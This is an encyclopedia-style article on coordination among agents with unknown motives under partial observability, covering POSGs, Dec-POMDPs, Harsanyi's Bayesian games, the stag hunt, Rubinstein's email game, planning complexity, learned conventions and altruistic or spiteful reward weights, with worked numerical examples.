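# Coordinating with agents of unknown motives under partial observability

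## The setting: what each agent sees, wants and believes

Coordinating with agents of unknown motives under partial observability is a problem in game theory and in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by acting in a shared environment. In both fields, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, firm, robot or program. The problem arises when agents could do better together than apart, while each sees only part of the situation, does not know whether the others want it to do well or badly, and has some stake in how the others fare.

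Suppose Ana and Ben work for the same company in different cities. Each can spend the week on a joint bid for a contract or on routine work. The bid pays best if both work on it, but anyone who works on it alone wastes the week. Ana has read the client's letter, Ben has taken the client's phone call, and neither can watch the other work. Ana also does not know what Ben wants. He may be fond of her, he may care only about his own bonus, or he may want her job and be pleased to see her fail.

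Ana and Ben act under *partial observability*, meaning each receives only an incomplete or noisy observation of the situation and of what the other does. Ben has a *reward type*, the part of his objective that Ana does not know. His objective may be a *linked reward*, one that includes her reward as well as his own. The *reward weight* is the amount his objective changes when her reward rises by one. Ben is benevolent toward Ana if the weight is positive, selfish if it is zero and adversarial if it is negative. This weight is the main thing she does not know about him. A *partner* is any other agent whose actions affect the outcome, so Ben is Ana's partner even if he is working against her.

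### Observations, histories and policies

A formal model of such a situation starts with the *state*, a description of everything that matters at a given moment, such as what the client wants and how far each half of the bid has got. Agents take *actions*, and the state changes in response. After each step, an agent receives an *observation*, which may reveal only part of the state, and a *reward*, a number that measures how well the step went for that agent. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes reinforcement learning as a class of methods for sequential decision tasks of this kind. The agent looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of its rewards.

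Under partial observability, an agent's latest observation may not reveal the whole state, and earlier ones can add information. The agent therefore has to act on its *history*, the sequence of its observations and actions so far. A policy maps each possible history to an action or a probability distribution over actions.

Histories grow with every step. A single agent can avoid storing them by keeping a *belief*, a probability distribution over what it does not know. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a sensor that reports which of two rooms holds an object and is right 85 percent of the time. An agent that starts from even odds and gets the reading "left" should put the probability of the left room at 0.85, and after another "left" at about 0.97. The agent needs only this probability, not the past readings, to make its next choice.

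### The general model and its cooperative special case

With several agents in one environment, each with its own observations and its own rewards, the model becomes a *partially observable stochastic game*, or POSG. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it as a tuple, that is, an ordered list of ingredients:

⟨I, S, b₀, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}⟩

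- I is a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n.
- S is a finite set of states, and b₀ gives the probability of starting in each of them.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from every agent makes up a joint action, a.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive. One observation for every agent makes up a joint observation, o.
- P(s′, o | s, a) is the probability that joint action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′ and produces joint observation o.
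- Rᵢ(s, a) is the reward of agent i when the agents take joint action a in state s.

At each stage of the game, all the agents act simultaneously, and then each receives its reward and observation. The number of stages is the game's *horizon*, and each agent tries to maximise the sum of its own rewards over all the stages. Since Ana never sees Ben's observations, her policy can depend only on her own history.

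A *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, is a POSG in which all agents have the same reward function, so that R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it this way. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) uses a version in which a single function R replaces the list of rewards and the agents cannot explicitly share information.

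Garrido-Merchán's example of a Dec-POMDP has two rescuers and one victim, who is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each rescuer receives a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8, then chooses a door. The pair scores 10 if both choose the correct door, −10 if both choose the wrong one, and receives a penalty if they split up. Because they share this score, neither has to doubt that the other wants the same thing. Both signals are wrong 4 percent of the time, so even if the rescuers could share their signals, they would sometimes go to the wrong door together.

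In a Dec-POMDP all agents share one reward, so some joint policy is best for everybody, and a planner could in principle compute it and give each agent its part. Once rewards differ, a joint policy that is best for Ana may be bad for Ben. *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) sorts POSGs by how the agents' rewards relate. Cooperative games have one reward function for all, two-player zero-sum games have exactly opposed rewards, and general-sum games place no restriction on rewards. An agent that does not know its partner's reward type does not know which of these games it is playing. The POSG tuple does not represent this uncertainty, because it lists every Rᵢ as part of the rules.

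### Join or Stay

The difficulty appears even in a game with two agents and two choices. Each agent picks *Join* (a week on the joint bid) or *Stay* (routine work). If both join, each receives 4. An agent that joins alone receives 0. An agent that stays receives 2, whatever the other does. The table gives Ana's payoff first.

| | Ben joins | Ben stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana joins** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
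| **Ana stays** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after a story in which each hunter can catch a hare alone but needs the others to catch a stag.

Suppose for the moment that both agents are selfish and that both know it. The usual solution concept is then the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In the table, mutual joining is an equilibrium because an agent that switches to Stay drops from 4 to 2. Mutual staying is also an equilibrium, since switching to Join lowers an agent's payoff from 2 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each agent joins with probability one half. Joining and staying then both have an expected payoff of 2, so neither agent can gain by changing its policy.

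Both agents prefer the equilibrium that pays 4, but nothing in the definition selects it. A common reward would not remove the bad equilibrium either. If each agent received the total of the two payoffs, each would earn 8 if both joined, 4 if both stayed and 2 if only one joined. When both are staying, an agent that switches alone would still lower the total from 4 to 2. Garrido-Merchán proves more generally that every optimal joint policy of a Dec-POMDP is a Nash equilibrium, but that a Nash equilibrium can fall short of the optimum by any amount.

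A learning agent has to reach one of these equilibria by practice, most commonly through *self-play*, in which agents learn by playing copies of themselves or of each other. Murphy describes it as modelling the opponent with the agent's own policy, usually in several versions so that the agent does not adapt too closely to one. In Join or Stay, the outcome depends on where the learning starts. Against a copy that joins with probability q, joining yields 4q on average and staying yields 2. If each copy improves its own choice while treating the other's as fixed, both move toward Join when q starts above one half and toward Stay when it starts below. Training does not include a partner that wants the agent to fail in either case. An agent that has learned to join because its copies join will receive 0 with a partner that stays.

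When Ana and Ben play several rounds, they receive their payoffs only after the last round. If Ana received her payoff after each round, she would know from a 0 that Ben had stayed. She would learn nothing from a round in which she stayed, since staying gives her 2 whatever Ben does. Because the payoffs are delayed, she can learn about Ben during play only from her observations. The agents in *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014), by contrast, learn their own rewards as they play, though they never see one another's actions or observations.

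### Harsanyi's chance move

Now suppose Ana does not know what Ben wants. Her choice depends on what she thinks his payoffs are. If he is selfish, his choice depends on whether he expects her to join, and therefore on what he thinks her payoffs are. Her choice then also depends on what she thinks he believes about her payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called these first-order, second-order and third-order expectations and saw that the sequence never ends. He thought this infinite regress was the basic reason the theory of such games had made so little progress. Nash had worked on games in which each player knew the others' preferences, an assumption Harsanyi dropped (Econlib).

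His solution was to start the game with a lottery, run by chance, which game theorists call "nature". The lottery gives each player a *type*, which fixes its payoffs and what it knows or believes about the other players. Each player learns only its own type, but all players know the lottery's probabilities. Their uncertainty about each other is now uncertainty about the outcome of a chance event, like a card player's uncertainty about an opponent's hand, and ordinary game theory can handle that. Modern authors call the result a *Bayesian game*.

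In Harsanyi's example, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs or financial resources. He replaces this game with one that begins with four random events. Two determine the firms' costs and resources, and the other two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm sees the two outcomes that concern it, and both know the joint distribution of all four. Everything a firm could believe about its rival's beliefs follows from that distribution, so the model no longer needs an endless chain of expectations.

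The device covers more than hidden tastes. Harsanyi lists three ways players can be ignorant of the rules: they may not know what physical outcome their choices will produce, how much some player values an outcome, or which strategies some player has available. He reduces all three to ignorance about payoffs. For instance, an army that does not know how many guns the enemy has can model the enemy as able to use any number of guns, but with a payoff so low for using guns it lacks that it would never choose to.

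In Join or Stay, suppose Ben is friendly with probability p and hostile with probability 1 − p, and that a friendly partner always joins and a hostile one always stays. Ben learns his type and Ana does not. Written as a POSG, the game has two states, "Ben is friendly" and "Ben is hostile", with starting probabilities p and 1 − p. Ben's opening observation reveals the state and Ana's reveals nothing, so her uncertainty about Ben's type is now a case of partial observability.

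Ana is selfish, so she compares her own expected payoffs:

- Join: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- Stay: 2

She should join only if 4p is at least 2, which means the chance that Ben is friendly is at least one half. Joining is worth 2.4 at p = 0.6, more than the 2 she gets by staying, but only 1.6 at p = 0.4. At p = 0.5 both choices are worth 2, and she would gain most from knowing Ben's type before choosing. She could then join a friend and stay away from an enemy, which would raise her average from 2 to 3.

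The threshold depends on the payoffs. It equals the safe payoff minus the payoff for joining alone, divided by the payoff for joining together minus the payoff for joining alone, which here is (2 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 1/2. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the stag hunt, the payoffs are 4 for hunting the stag together, 1 for hunting it alone and 3 for hunting the hare, so a hunter needs at least a two-thirds chance that the other will join the stag hunt.

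The device does not supply the value of p. For most of his analysis, Harsanyi assumes that the players' beliefs are consistent, meaning that they could all derive from one distribution that everybody knows. He later extends the theory to players with inconsistent beliefs. It is plausible that two firms in an old industry would share an estimate of typical costs, but a shared estimate is much less plausible in Ana's case, because nobody has told her what share of colleagues in Ben's position are secretly rivals, and a rival would have good reason to dispute the figure.

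Harsanyi also offers an easier way to interpret p. We can imagine that chance picks Ben himself from a population containing several types, and that p is the share of friendly people in it. This replaces the lottery over Ben's attributes. In reinforcement learning the population is real, since it consists of the partners an agent meets in training. Garrido-Merchán points out that the agent's behavior depends on the mixture of partners, and that changing the mixture changes the learned policy even when every individual partner stays the same. In Join or Stay, an agent should learn to join if 60 percent of its training partners are friendly, and to stay if 40 percent are.

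### Not knowing the state, the action or the aim

Harsanyi's device treats a partner's motive formally like any other hidden fact. In practice, what an agent is uncertain about still matters, because different kinds of uncertainty have different remedies.

The rescuers are uncertain about the *state* because they do not know which door hides the victim. A better sensor would help them, and they do not need to consider deception because a door has no motives.

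Agents can be uncertain about each other's *actions* even when they know the state and share the same goals. Bernstein and colleagues test their method on a channel shared by two senders, which carries only one message at a time. If both transmit at once, the messages collide. Both senders are rewarded for the total number of messages that get through, so neither doubts the other's goals. But even if each could see that both had a message waiting, each would still have to guess whether the other was about to transmit. Agreeing on a rule for who transmits when would remove that uncertainty, as would seeing the other's choice before making one's own.

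Ana is uncertain about Ben's aims. Agreeing on a rule in advance helps little if he may want it to fail. Watching him helps only partly, because different aims can produce the same action. A hostile Ben stays, but so does a selfish Ben who expects Ana to stay. Even if Ana knew his aim, she might not be able to predict his action, since two selfish agents who know each other's payoffs can end up in either of two equilibria.

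Game theory has separate names for these cases. A game has *imperfect* information when players cannot see some of the moves, including chance moves, and *incomplete* information when they do not know the rules, which include one another's payoffs. Murphy explains the difference using the POSG. With imperfect information, an agent needs a distribution over the hidden states of a known game, and with incomplete information, it needs one over the parameters of the game itself. Harsanyi showed how to turn incomplete information into imperfect information. The conversion is mathematically valid, but a type, unlike a door, belongs to someone who may want to hide it, and Ben may choose his moves partly to hide his.

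## What partial observability alone does to coordination

Partial observability makes coordination harder even between partners who trust each other completely. Ana may know that Ben wants exactly what she wants, but if she has not heard his phone call and he has not read her letter, neither can be sure what the other will do next.

### Beliefs about what the other has seen

An agent acting alone can replace its history with a belief about the state, because its history holds all the available information about the state. Garrido-Merchán explains why this fails with two agents, Ana and Ben. Ana's payoff depends on what Ben does, which depends on his history, which she hasn't seen. She therefore needs a joint belief about the state and Ben's history. But Ben chooses his action partly by guessing at her history, which creates an endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs, like the one Harsanyi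 found for beliefs about payoffs. In general, no finite summary can replace this hierarchy, although models called interactive POMDPs can cut it off at a fixed depth.

The two rescuers each receive a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8. A rescuer who hears "right" should assign a probability of 0.8 to the victim being behind the right door, and the chance that her partner also heard "right" is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. These probabilities alone don't determine which door she should enter, because that also depends on how her partner chooses his. Suppose the pair loses 20 points for splitting up. If her partner follows his own signal, she should enter the right door. If the two have agreed always to enter the left door, she should enter the left one, even though her belief about the victim is the same, because going there with him scores −6 on average and splitting up scores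 −20.

The size of the penalty also decides whether the signals are any use. When both rescuers follow their signals, they enter the correct door together 64 percent of the time, enter the wrong door together 4 percent of the time, and split up 32 percent of the time. If splitting up scores p, their average score is

0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 + 0.32p = 6 + 0.32p

If the two rescuers ignore their signals and always enter the same door, they are right half the time and average 0. Garrido-Merchán compares this with following the signals under two penalties, p = −2 and p = −20. When p is −2, following the signals averages 5.36, the most the pair can achieve with private signals. When p is −20, following them averages −0.4, and ignoring them is the best of the sixteen possible pairs of rules. A planner who saw both signals would send both rescuers to the same door and average 6 under either penalty.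 Keeping the signals private lowers the pair's best average by 0.64 points in the first case and 6 in the second.

Whether private information is worth using depends on both the penalty for miscoordination and the quality of the information. Garrido-Merchán concludes that only the penalty matters, but at an accuracy of 0.8 the break-even penalty is −18.75, so −20 is only just too severe. With signals of accuracy 0.81, the rescuers would do slightly better by following them even at −20. The paper is still right to advise that agents ignoring their sensors after training may have found the best policy available to them.

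### Why confirmations may not help

The rescuers could avoid the problem by telling each other what they heard, if every message arrived. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) examines what happens when messages occasionally fail to arrive. Two players face one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the informed player's computer emails the other player if they face the riskier game. The other computer automatically confirms receipt, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost.

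The argument also works in Join or Stay with one addition. Suppose the client is open to a joint bid with probability one half, and joining yields 0 if the client is not. Only Ana learns whether the client is open. If the client is open, the automatic exchange begins, and each message has a 10 percent chance of failing. Each agent knows how many messages its own computer has sent.

- If Ana knows that the client is not open, she stays.
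- If Ben has received nothing, either the client is not open (probability 0.5) or the client is open and Ana's message failed (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The chance that the client is open is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. Joining is worth at most 0.36, so he stays.
- If Ana's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation, either her message failed (0.1) or Ben's reply did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). Her message is the likelier failure, at 53 percent, and in that case Ben stays. Joining is worth at most 4 × 0.47, or about 1.9, so she stays too.
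- If Ben's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, he faces the same odds about Ana, and he stays.

The same reasoning applies at every later count. If each message fails with probability ε, the chance that an agent's own last message failed is ε/(ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε), which is always above one half. Even after ten confirmations, when Ana knows that Ben knows that she knows that the client is open, and so on for several more layers, both agents stay. Rubinstein contrasts this with *common knowledge*, in which the layers never end. With any finite number of layers, the players can be in a very different strategic situation from the one they would face with common knowledge.

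The result depends on the payoffs. In Join or Stay, an agent must be at least 50 percent sure that its partner will join before joining itself. In the encyclopedia's version, where coordinating on the risky action yields 2 and attempting it alone loses 4, the agent must be at least two-thirds sure. If joining together in Join or Stay yielded 5, Ana would need only a 40 percent chance that Ben would join. Both joining whenever the first message arrives would then be an equilibrium.

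Coordination also depends on how the news travels. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate on the risky action if messages fail rarely enough. In Join or Stay, a mediator who wrote separately to Ana and Ben, with the same 10 percent failure rate, would leave each recipient 90 percent sure that the other had heard. Joining would then be worth 3.6, even without confirmations. According to *Faulty Communication*, however, coordination still fails under the original protocol with more realistic timing, or with extra players who meet publicly but never all together. All these messages are true when they arrive, unlike the corrupted reports that researchers have introduced among language models.

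### The cost of planning for everyone

Agents that cannot rely on messages could have a planner compute their best joint policy beforehand. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved how hard this computation is when all agents share one reward. With two or more agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states, it is *NEXP-complete* to decide whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy whose expected total reward reaches a given number. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time exponential in the size of the problem, and an NEXP-complete problem is as hard as any in the class.

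Therefore, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. This is proven without assuming P ≠ NP or any other unproven conjecture, unlike most hardness results in computer science. Exact algorithms will also most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas exponential time is enough for problems with a single agent under partial observability. The number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of steps. With two actions and two possible observations per step, an agent has seven possible histories over three steps, and so 2⁷ = 128 policies. Two agents have 16,384 pairs of policies. Adding a fourth step raises the number of pairs to more than a billion.

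The proof builds a game from a puzzle in which square tiles must cover a grid so that neighbouring tiles match. Two positions on the grid are drawn at random, and each agent receives one of them bit by bit, then names a tile for it. The pair scores 0 if the two answers could belong to one correct tiling and −1 otherwise, so identical positions must get identical tiles and neighbouring positions must get tiles that match. Since neither agent sees the other's position, they can be sure of scoring 0 only if both answer from the same complete tiling. The grid is exponentially larger than the description of the game.

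Bernstein and colleagues proved the same result for three or more agents whose observations, put together, reveal the state exactly, so noise is not the source of the difficulty. Their proof adds a third agent that sees everything but can do nothing. The result concerns the worst case, and small problems such as the rescuers' remain easy. But *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that settling for a near-optimal policy does not remove the difficulty in general, and that the problem becomes undecidable with an infinite horizon.

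### Turning many agents into one

A planner can still convert the problem into a single-agent one by choosing rules instead of actions. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagine a coordinator who sees only the *common information*, the information that all agents share. Because Ana's right action may depend on the letter, which the coordinator hasn't seen, the coordinator chooses a *prescription* for her, a rule that assigns an action to each thing she might have read. The agents then apply their prescriptions mechanically.

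Their smallest example has two controllers, each with two possible actions. Both see one shared binary signal, and each also sees a private one. Each controller can receive four combinations of signals, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, which makes 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator handles each value of the shared signal separately. For each value, each controller has four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs, so the coordinator finds an equally good answer by comparing only 32 pairs. Over many steps, the coordinator's task becomes an ordinary single-agent problem under partial observability, with the controllers' private information as part of the hidden state.

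When the agents share no information during play, the planner can track an *occupancy state*, the probability of each combination of state and histories, given the rules chosen so far. For the rescuers, it has eight entries once the signals have arrived. If the victim is on the left, the entries are 0.32 for two "left" signals, 0.08 for each mixed pair and 0.02 for two "right" signals. The other four are the same with left and right swapped. Given the agents' next rules, the planner can compute the next occupancy state with certainty, because the distribution already includes all the randomness. The planner tracks both agents' histories jointly, so it does not need the hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs.

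This approach has to search a very large number of rules. With three agents, eight possible private observations and four actions, each agent has 4⁸ = 65,536 prescriptions, or rules that assign an action to each observation. Garrido-Merchán counts about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations for a single step. Peralez and colleagues choose one agent's rule at a time, although the agents still act simultaneously. This reduces the computation in a planning step from doubly exponential to polynomial but lengthens the planning horizon, and in their tests it outperformed earlier near-optimal solvers. The number of histories still grows exponentially with time. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) applies occupancy states to two players with opposed rewards, and the very large decision space remains the main difficulty there.

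### Conventions and new partners

Both reductions assume that one planner writes every agent's rules. Without knowing Ben's rules, nobody can calculate how likely he is to have any given history or how he will act on it. The assumption holds during self-play training, because each agent adapts to the partner it trains with, but it fails when the agent meets someone new.

Garrido-Merchán gives a minimal example. Two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. One training run may settle on "always 0" and another on "always 1". Agents from the same run score perfectly together, but an agent from the first run scores 0 with an agent from the second. The rescuers can do worse, because splitting up scores −20. One pair may learn always to enter the left door and another always to enter the right. Each pair averages 0, but a mixed pair scores −20 every time. All these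 agents are benevolent and have learned an optimal policy, and the problem doesn't show up in their training scores. To detect it, Garrido-Merchán recommends *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

New partners might repair the mismatch by learning from each other, but this is harder when they cannot see each other's actions. Boutilier (2013), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, simulated two agents that each move left or right and score 1 if they end up in the same place. Each counts the other's past moves and chooses the best response. When actions are visible and reliable, both agents switch sides after a mismatch and miss each other again. Their counts are then even, so both choose at random and match with probability one half.

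In the harder version, an action sometimes fails and moves the agent the wrong way, and each agent sees only where both ended up. Each now adds a fraction to its count for every move the other might have made. The counts are almost never exactly equal, so after an initial mismatch the agents can keep switching sides at the same time until an action fails. Boutilier found that more reliable actions made coordination slower, because fewer failures broke the cycle.

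His remedy uses common information. When both agents end up on the left, both rule out the right from then on, even if both had aimed right and failed. Each can work out that the other has done the same. If they instead used private knowledge, such as their intended moves, they could commit to different conventions and never reconsider. The method needs outcomes that both agents see and that distinguish one good convention from another, which two strangers meeting for a single round don't have.

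### Gifts that nobody sees

Hidden actions can also prevent agents from learning a useful habit. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent earns another 1 when both doors are open. To earn that shared reward, the first agent to use the key must drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and one that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner has already used it. Dropping the key is thus a "hidden gift". Unlike joining in Join or Stay, it carries no risk, because an agent that has opened its door has no further use for the key.

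All nine trained algorithms had some memory of past observations. Every one ended with both doors open less often than agents that acted at random.

| Algorithm | Main feature | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| VDN, QMIX, QTRAN | Combine the agents' value estimates into a team value | Never to drop the key |
| MAVEN | Adds coordinated exploration | Never to drop the key |
| COMA | Compares each action with the alternatives | To drop the key occasionally, without joint success |
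| MAPPO | Uses a shared value estimate in training | To open their own doors and almost never drop the key |
| SAF | Lets agents exchange learned signals | To open their own doors and almost never drop the key |
| IPPO | Trains agents separately and limits each policy update | To drop the key sometimes, with slight joint success |
| Policy gradient | Trains agents separately without that limit | To drop the key occasionally, with slight joint success |

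Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. Telling them their own last action helped only the plain policy-gradient agents, which then did much better than random, though their success still varied widely. Without that information, the giver could not connect the later reward with its own gift. This suggests that a better record of an agent's own actions can reduce some failures under partial observability, even when its view of its partner stays the same.

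Malenfant and Richards attribute the instability to the partner's learning. Once agent j has opened its door, any further reward depends on agent i's policy, which changes during training. They therefore add a term to j's policy gradient, the direction in which j adjusts its parameters:

∇ⱼJ = E[∇ⱼ log πⱼ(aⱼ | oⱼ) Q(oⱼ, aⱼ) + ∇ⱼ∇ᵢJ_c Ψⱼ]

The first part is the standard update, which makes an action aⱼ more likely after observation oⱼ if its estimated value Q is high. In the second part, J_c is the expected collective reward, and ∇ⱼ∇ᵢJ_c measures how the effect of i's parameters on that reward changes with j's parameters. The factor Ψⱼ is the reciprocal of the average log-probability that j's policy assigns to its action at the end of a successful episode. In a simpler version called "self-correction", each agent uses only its own policy and parameters.

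Over longer training, the policy-gradient agents reached a fairly high success rate with or without the correction. Self-correction gave the steadiest results. It was also steadier than LOLA, an established method that accounts for how a partner learns but needs access to the partner's policy. Self-correction instead requires knowing in advance which part of the reward is collective. The experiments support the method better than the derivation does. The derivation assumes that the episode succeeded, and the 2025 preprint and the later published version define Ψ differently: one uses the gradient of the log-probability, and the other uses the log-probability itself.

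### When seeing less helps

Poorer observations can also improve the outcome. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, studied two learning agents that face either a stag hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma with equal probability. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. With perfect observation, the agents learned to defect in the dilemma. A little noise in their observations lowered their rewards, but above a critical level of noise, cooperating in both games became a stable outcome that gave both agents higher rewards than they had received with perfect observation.

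A variant of Join or Stay shows why. Suppose the agents play the usual game half the time and a dilemma the other half. In the dilemma, joining together still gives each agent 4 and joining alone still gives 0, but staying gives 5 if the other joins and 1 if not. Agents that can tell the games apart stay in the dilemma and can join in the usual game, for an average of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. If neither can tell them apart, staying against a partner that always joins gives (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 on average, while joining gives 4, so both can keep joining. With partial noise, an agent that sees "dilemma" and is right with probability c expects 5c + 2(1 − c) from staying against such a partner. This exceeds 4 only if c is above two-thirds, so the critical error rate is one-third.

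A rational agent acting alone cannot gain from worse information, but agents can gain here because the information also changes what their partners can expect. Noise does not guarantee cooperation, since mutual defection also remained stable in the simulations and the outcome depended on the agents' initial policies. The agents were simple learners that treated each observation as the true state, although Barfuss and Mann point out that game theorists already knew of such equilibria among rational players.

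Both agents benefit only if both also see poorly. When only one agent's observations were very noisy, that agent learned to cooperate in both games while the other defected in the dilemma. In the variant of Join or Stay, the informed agent would average (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5 and the uninformed one (0 + 4)/2 = 2, which is less than either earned when both could see. Each agent therefore gains by improving its own sight while the other's stays poor. Barfuss and Mann suggest that an outside authority may have to control the flow of information to keep both agents uncertain.

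## When one agent's reward depends on another's

So far Ben has been either a friend who always joins or an enemy who always stays. Attitudes come in degrees, and the reward weight measures them. If r_B is Ben's own reward and r_A is Ana's, his linked reward is

u_B = r_B + a r_A

With a = 0.5, Ben would give up as much as half a point to gain her one, and with a = −0.5, he would give up as much as half a point to make her lose one.

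With many agents, agent i puts a separate weight aᵢⱼ on each partner j:

uᵢ = rᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ rⱼ, summed over all j other than i

In matrix form this is u = Wr, where W has ones on its diagonal and the weights everywhere else. If Ana is selfish and Ben has a weight of −0.5 on her, W is

| | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's objective** | 1 | 0 |
| **Ben's objective** | −0.5 | 1 |

Each row of the matrix holds one agent's attitudes, which need not be mutual, since Ana can be fond of someone who resents her. Anyone who knew the whole matrix could replace r with u to get an ordinary POSG. But Ana knows only her own row. Some training methods prepare agents for not knowing the other rows by drawing the matrix at random.

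A weight also depends on the units of reward. If Ben counts his own bonus in pounds and Ana's in pence, the same attitude has a weight a hundred times smaller. *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) therefore requires all players' payoffs to be in the same units, which is easy in a laboratory that pays everyone in money. Dziewulski and Wozny (2026) avoid the problem by describing an altruist without numbers, using a function that takes the other person's preferences and returns the altruist's own. Their approach is more general, but the arithmetic that follows needs numerical weights.

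### How much ill will cooperation can survive

Suppose Ben is sure that Ana will join. If he joins too, each of them receives 4, and his linked reward is 4 + 4a. If he stays, he receives 2 and she receives 0, so his linked reward is 2. He prefers to join when

4 + 4a ≥ 2, that is, when a ≥ −1/2

Ben can thus wish Ana harm and still work on the bid. If he doesn't join, she gets 4 fewer points, but he gets 2 fewer himself, so he joins unless hurting her is worth at least 2 points to him. In general, he joins if the weight he gives her reward is above a threshold, which is minus the ratio of his gain from joining to hers. In Garrido-Merchán's stag hunt, where playing safe earns a higher reward, the threshold is −1/3.

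If Ben is sure that Ana will stay, his weight makes no difference. She receives 2 whatever he does, and joining would only cost him his own 2. In between, when he thinks she will join with probability q, joining beats staying if 4q(1 + a) ≥ 2, or

q ≥ 1 / (2(1 + a))

| Ben's weight on Ana | Chance of her joining that he needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.25 | 67% |
| −0.5 | 100% |
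| Below −0.5 | He never joins |

Even mild ill will makes Ben harder to reassure, though it takes much more to make him a saboteur. The same formula applies to Ana's weight on Ben's reward, so a benevolent Ana should take a chance on a partner that a selfish Ana would avoid. Goodwill should also help in self-play. Two learners with weights of 1 reach mutual joining if they start out joining more than a quarter of the time, while selfish learners need to start above half. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) cites an experiment by Peysakhovich and Lerer in which agents that added the others' rewards to their own found the cooperative equilibrium of stag hunts more often than selfish agents did. However, mutual staying is still an equilibrium at every weight, so goodwill makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

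### Shared rewards, social orientations and fairness

A shared reward is the special case in which every entry of W is 1. Ana and Ben then both maximise r_A + r_B, and the game is a Dec-POMDP. With any other weights their objectives can conflict, even if both weights are positive. If each gives the other's reward a weight of 0.5, Ana will turn down an outcome that lowers r_A by 3 and raises r_B by 4.

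Psychologists often describe attitudes by an angle φ, called a *social value orientation*:

uᵢ = cos φ · rᵢ + sin φ · r̄

Here r̄ is the average reward of the others. An agent with an angle of 0 is selfish, and one at 45 degrees weights its own reward and r̄ equally. With two agents, dividing by cos φ gives the linked reward with a = tan φ, so the threshold of −1/2 corresponds to an angle of about −27 degrees. At 90 degrees, an agent puts no weight on its own reward, which the linked reward can't represent with any finite a.

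*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) uses a third form, (1 − w) rᵢ + w rⱼ, where w is the share of concern given to the other agent, so a = w/(1 − w). Agents with different values of w played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Agents with strong and similar concern for each other kept cooperating. When one agent cared much more than the other, the less caring agent exploited it.

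In a single round, cooperating with a partner that cooperates is worthwhile if 3 ≥ 5(1 − w), or w ≥ 0.4. Cooperating with a partner that defects is worthwhile if 5w ≥ 1, or w ≥ 0.2. An agent with w above 0.4 therefore cooperates whatever its partner does, and a selfish partner can earn 5 every round by defecting. This risk depends on whether the partner profits from being helped. A benevolent Ana does not face it in Join or Stay, because her partner gains nothing if she joins while he stays, and if she expects him to stay, she will stay too.

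Albarracin and colleagues also tested agents that learned to predict their partner but had no concern for it. Better prediction did not make these agents cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent mostly uses its predictions to work out when defecting will benefit it.

*Inequity aversion*, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, differs more deeply from a linked reward. For two agents it is

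uᵢ = rᵢ − α max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The agent loses α for each point by which it is behind its partner and β for each point by which it is ahead. It therefore wants the partner to lose points when the partner is ahead and gain them when the partner is behind, so no fixed weight on the partner's reward can represent its preferences.

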